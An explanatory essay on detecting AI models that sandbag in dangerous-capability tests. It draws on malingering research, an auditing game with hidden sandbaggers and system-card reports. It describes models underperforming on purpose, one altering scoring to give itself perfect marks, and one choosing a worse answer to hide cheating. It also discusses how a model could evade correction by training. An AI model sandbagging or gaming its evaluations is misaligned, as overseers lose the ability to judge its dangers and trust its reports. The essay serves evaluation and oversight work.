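Suppose a model with a dangerous ability passes a test for it 95% of the time when it tries, and a model without the ability passes 1% of the time. A pass is then 95 times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it, and a fail is about 20 times as likely from a model without it as from one with it. If a fifth of the able models fail on purpose, the likelihood ratio for a pass is still 76, but the ratio for a fail drops to about 4.

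### People who pretend to have lost their memory

Psychologists have the same problem with people who may gain from seeming impaired, such as someone claiming compensation for a head injury. One solution is a forced-choice test. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 line drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 25 right.

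Someone who guesses will get 15 or fewer right only about 3 times in 1,000, so such a low score suggests that the person knew many of the right answers and avoided them. But the test catches only people who overdo the pretence. Someone who remembers every drawing and deliberately misses 20 scores 30, which is above chance, and someone who secretly tosses a coin for each pair looks exactly like a guesser.

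Most people with genuine memory problems find the test easy, so examiners usually set the threshold for suspicion much higher, at around 45. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Martin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies. The usual cut-offs wrongly flagged 2 to 4% of genuine cases and caught only 46 to 56% of people who were feigning. Taking the middle of each range, people who are feigning are about 17 times as likely to fail as genuine cases, but genuine cases are only about twice as likely to pass as people who are feigning. The test is unreliable for people with dementia, who fail it too often.

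Even a failed test can be inconclusive if few people feign. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, cite an earlier review in which tests of this kind caught 69% of invalid performances on average and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. In an early survey, psychologists expected about 8% of ordinary patients to give invalid results. At that rate, only 38% of the patients who fail performed invalidly. In a later survey the figure was 15%, which raises the share to 55%. An invalid result doesn't prove that the patient was lying, because some patients don't engage with the task.

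People can also recognise the test. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, a test caught 16 of 20 people told to feign memory problems, but eight of the 20 afterwards identified it as the test for malingering. Adding a second, less obvious test raised the number caught to 18. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, studied 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment and also found that several tests produced more below-chance scores than one. More people scored below chance on sections that seemed harder than on sections that seemed easy.

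*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the below-chance test, which looks for scores worse than guessing, to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one model, Llama-3-8B, chose mainly by position. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks the second scores 25%, the same as guessing. Evaluators can expose this habit by shuffling the options, but according to the follow-up, a sophisticated model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a weaker one. The below-chance test is also useless when a task asks for a working program, because guessing scores zero and no score can be lower.

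### A game between two teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether evaluators could catch models that sandbag, or hide an ability. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

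Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless their input contained a hidden cue, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to see whether the blue team would mistake them for sandbagging.

To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every honest model. A referee also had to find its evidence for each accusation clear enough. The blue team could compare each model with a smaller one it knew was honest. It had 160 hours of work for the first phase, when it could study the models but not train them, and another 80 hours for the second, when it could also train them.

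| Model | What it was doing | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hiding ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hiding ability on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling them all honest. After the first phase it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger, but it still suspected the wrong models.

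Yew was a copy of the small honest model the blue team used for comparison, padded to look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size, so ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. Baobab scored 49.9% on a science test, and an AI agent helping to read the transcripts suggested that it had aimed for a score that was neither suspiciously weak nor suspiciously strong. A reader who interprets a middling score this way would probably find a low score suspicious too.

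The blue team had done better in a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team accused no model falsely and caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. Some mistakes in that game were obviously intentional, whereas Cedar's looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

### Which methods worked

In the first phase, the blue team relied mostly on changing the prompt. It expected a sandbagger to improve more than an honest model when given examples or encouragement. But the honest models often improved just as much, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew. Asking the models to incriminate themselves didn't work either.

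Probes, which read a model's internal activations, were more useful. The blue team trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and Cedar scored high on many tests, more consistently than any other model. However, Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and they failed completely on Oak. The team discovered this when it told Oak to underperform and Oak's probe score didn't rise. The team wasn't sure what the probes were detecting, so it gave little weight to their correct warning about Cedar.

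After the game, when they already knew the answers, the researchers tried adding random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. The best score with noise averaged about 9% higher than the normal score on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and about 4% higher where they weren't. The results varied too much for evaluators to rely on that difference.

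Further training worked best. For each task, the blue team trained the model on a single correct answer written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, but the researchers later found that the training would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points.

The size of an improvement can be misleading, though. The hidden cue raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain came from something other than the ability it had been hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. In noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the example leaked the answer. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could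 copy the winning moves from the example.

The training also had to use the task that the model was failing. Examples from most other tests raised Cedar's scores on all the tests, but they didn't raise Oak's score on the hacking test. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't raise either sandbagger's scores.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging by training models on the tested task. An evaluator who needs to know whether a model is dangerous can use the higher score without knowing why the first was low. Developers still need better detection methods to find out whether their models are deceiving them and whether the training has removed all the sandbagging.

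The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including the trial, so it can't provide reliable error rates. The sandbaggers had also learned to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that had to work out when to fail might reveal its plan in its reasoning, or it might be harder to correct. For example, it could do well whenever it recognised training and continue to fail elsewhere. It could also fail so consistently during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, that there would be no good answers to reward. For open-ended research, people may also be unable to write correct answers to train it on.

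### Reversing the incentive

Evaluators can also test for sandbagging by changing the consequences of the model's score. In one test from OpenAI's study of metagaming, a model answers questions after learning that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In a second version, it learns that a score below the same threshold will block its deployment. If the model tries equally hard in both versions, its scores should be about the same.

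Suppose a model answers 55% of 200 questions correctly when high scores block deployment, and 80% when low scores block it. Hard questions, poor tools or a confusing answer format could explain the 55%, but they would lower both scores. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is more than five times its standard error. The two versions of the test differ only in their consequences, so the gap is good evidence that the consequences affected the answers. If the model didn't cheat, it can also score at least 80%.

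For o3, the 2025 model in the study, the published comparison covers what the model wrote about being tested but does not include scores for the two versions of the quiz. These remarks became more common during training only in the version where high scores blocked deployment. Since o3 recognized both versions as tests, this suggests that the incentive to fail prompted the extra reasoning.

In the version that rewarded failure, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% of attempts late in that training to 10.8% in the released o3, even though OpenAI had given the model safety training in between. According to the study, the consequences for deployment or for the model's abilities seem to have been at least part of the reason. These figures describe an old model, so they can't be used to estimate how often current models sandbag.

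Because a model's true ability may be unknown, *Propensities Please* (2026) instead compares models' answers to data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that models that score too high will lose some of their abilities. This comparison is easy to run, but the note also introduces a dangerous subject, which might distract the model or make it refuse. Reversing the incentive in the note keeps the subject the same in both conditions.

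Equal scores in the two versions are weaker evidence than a gap, because the model may not have believed the threat, or may have recognised the comparison and failed equally often in both. It might also have learned to underperform on certain subjects whatever the consequences, as Oak did on hacking.

### Refusals, weak elicitation and the 2026 checks

A model that isn't hiding anything may still score low because it refuses a dangerous task, or because evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. Refusals are usually visible, and evaluators can get around them by testing a version of the model without the training that causes them. Better tools and more attempts help bring out a model's best performance. To show that a model underperformed deliberately, evaluators need evidence that it was avoiding success, such as reasoning that shows a plan to do badly or a score that changes with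 the consequences of doing well.

The causes can overlap. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model not to refuse openly might teach it to give poor answers instead. Safeguards can also block an ability without removing it. In 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. A poor result from Fable 5 on such a task would be weak evidence about what the underlying model can do.

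Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Of these, 597, all on biology, came from a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually unhelpful answers. A researcher then reviewed the 20 transcripts or parts of transcripts it flagged.

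Most of the cases had other explanations. In four, the model found a way to cheat but accepted a lower score instead. In another four, it kept to its original instructions even though the test software prompted it to do more. In five, it refused only after submitting a good answer, so the refusal didn't affect its score. In two, it altered the scoring to give itself perfect marks, so a high score wasn't always evidence of ability.

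In one case that Anthropic classified as possible sandbagging, a model was supposed to make predictions from data, but it found the true answers and used them. It noted that an error close to zero "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and chose a less accurate entry that still passed easily. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, because the model underperformed to hide the cheating, not to seem less able. An evaluator who saw only the score would have overestimated the model's honest performance.

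One case in 1,000 is reassuring about obvious sandbagging but is much weaker evidence about the subtle kind, because the search relied on reading transcripts, the same method the blue team used when it missed Cedar. When discussing the model's ability to evade safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of sandbagging remains because it had not trained the model on the specific tasks, which is the kind of training that exposed Cedar.

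In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. The same month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that seeing no failures in its alignment tests in general does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The strength of either developer's clean result as evidence depends on how often its checks would have caught a sandbagging model.

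The results for GPT-6.2 Astra were harder to interpret. According to the blogger thezvi, its scores fell slightly on one group of OpenAI's biology tests and rose slightly on a harder group. Of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and was, in effect, sandbagging.

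That is his inference, and OpenAI did not report it as a finding. The tests may have measured different skills, and refusals or weak elicitation could have lowered some scores. But success is better evidence of ability than failure is of inability, so Sequitur's result should count for more than a low score on a similar task, unless Sequitur's test had leaked or was easier. OpenAI had already classified the model's biological and chemical abilities as High under its safety framework, so it didn't rely on the low scores to justify weaker safeguards.

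### Reporting a low score

Suppose a developer's rules require extra safeguards if a model can solve 30 of 60 hacking tasks. The released version solves only 12. Before concluding that the model is safe, the evaluators try to raise its score.

| What the evaluators tried, each step added to the last | Tasks solved out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Released version | 12 |
| Version trained not to refuse | 15 |
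| Better tools and more attempts | 21 |
| Training on one worked solution to a similar task | 27 |

The evaluators should report every row. A reader who saw only the first would think the model could solve 20% of the tasks, and one who saw only the last wouldn't know how much help it needed. The worked solution should come from a task outside the 60, and the evaluators should check that the model didn't copy it or tamper with the scoring.

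Testers should also report how many attempts the model had, how much computing power they used and how many hours people spent on the work. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, the score of 27 is a minimum for what the model can do.

The report should say which signs of sandbagging the evaluators looked for and how often each check works. Evaluators can measure this by trying the checks on models known to be hiding an ability and on honest models with odd habits. If reading transcripts catches half of the sandbaggers and wrongly flags 10% of the honest models, a transcript check that finds nothing suspicious is only 1.8 times as likely with an honest model as with a sandbagger (0.9/0.5). Evaluators could get a different kind of evidence by reversing the incentive, so that the model has a reason to do well.

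Finally, the evaluators should estimate the highest plausible score. The model solved 27 of 60 tasks, or 45%, and the usual 95% margin for chance extends to about 58%. That upper limit applies only if the training brought out everything the model could do. If the same training recovered only half of the hidden ability in the practice models, the model could have been hiding the ability to solve twelve tasks rather than the six it gained. It might then be able to solve 33 tasks, or 55%, and the margin would extend to about 67%.

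If the training had produced no gain, this calculation couldn't set an upper limit, because doubling zero is still zero. The evaluators would then have to look at related tasks that the model had less reason to fail. A model that writes excellent programs but can't carry out a simple attack deserves further testing, although Yew is a reason not to assume that a model must be more able than it looks.

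In this example the plausible range extends well above 50%, so the evaluators can't report that the model is below the developer's threshold, even though it solved only a fifth of the tasks at first. The developer should add the safeguards and keep them at least until better elicitation or a larger set of tasks brings the upper limit below 50%.
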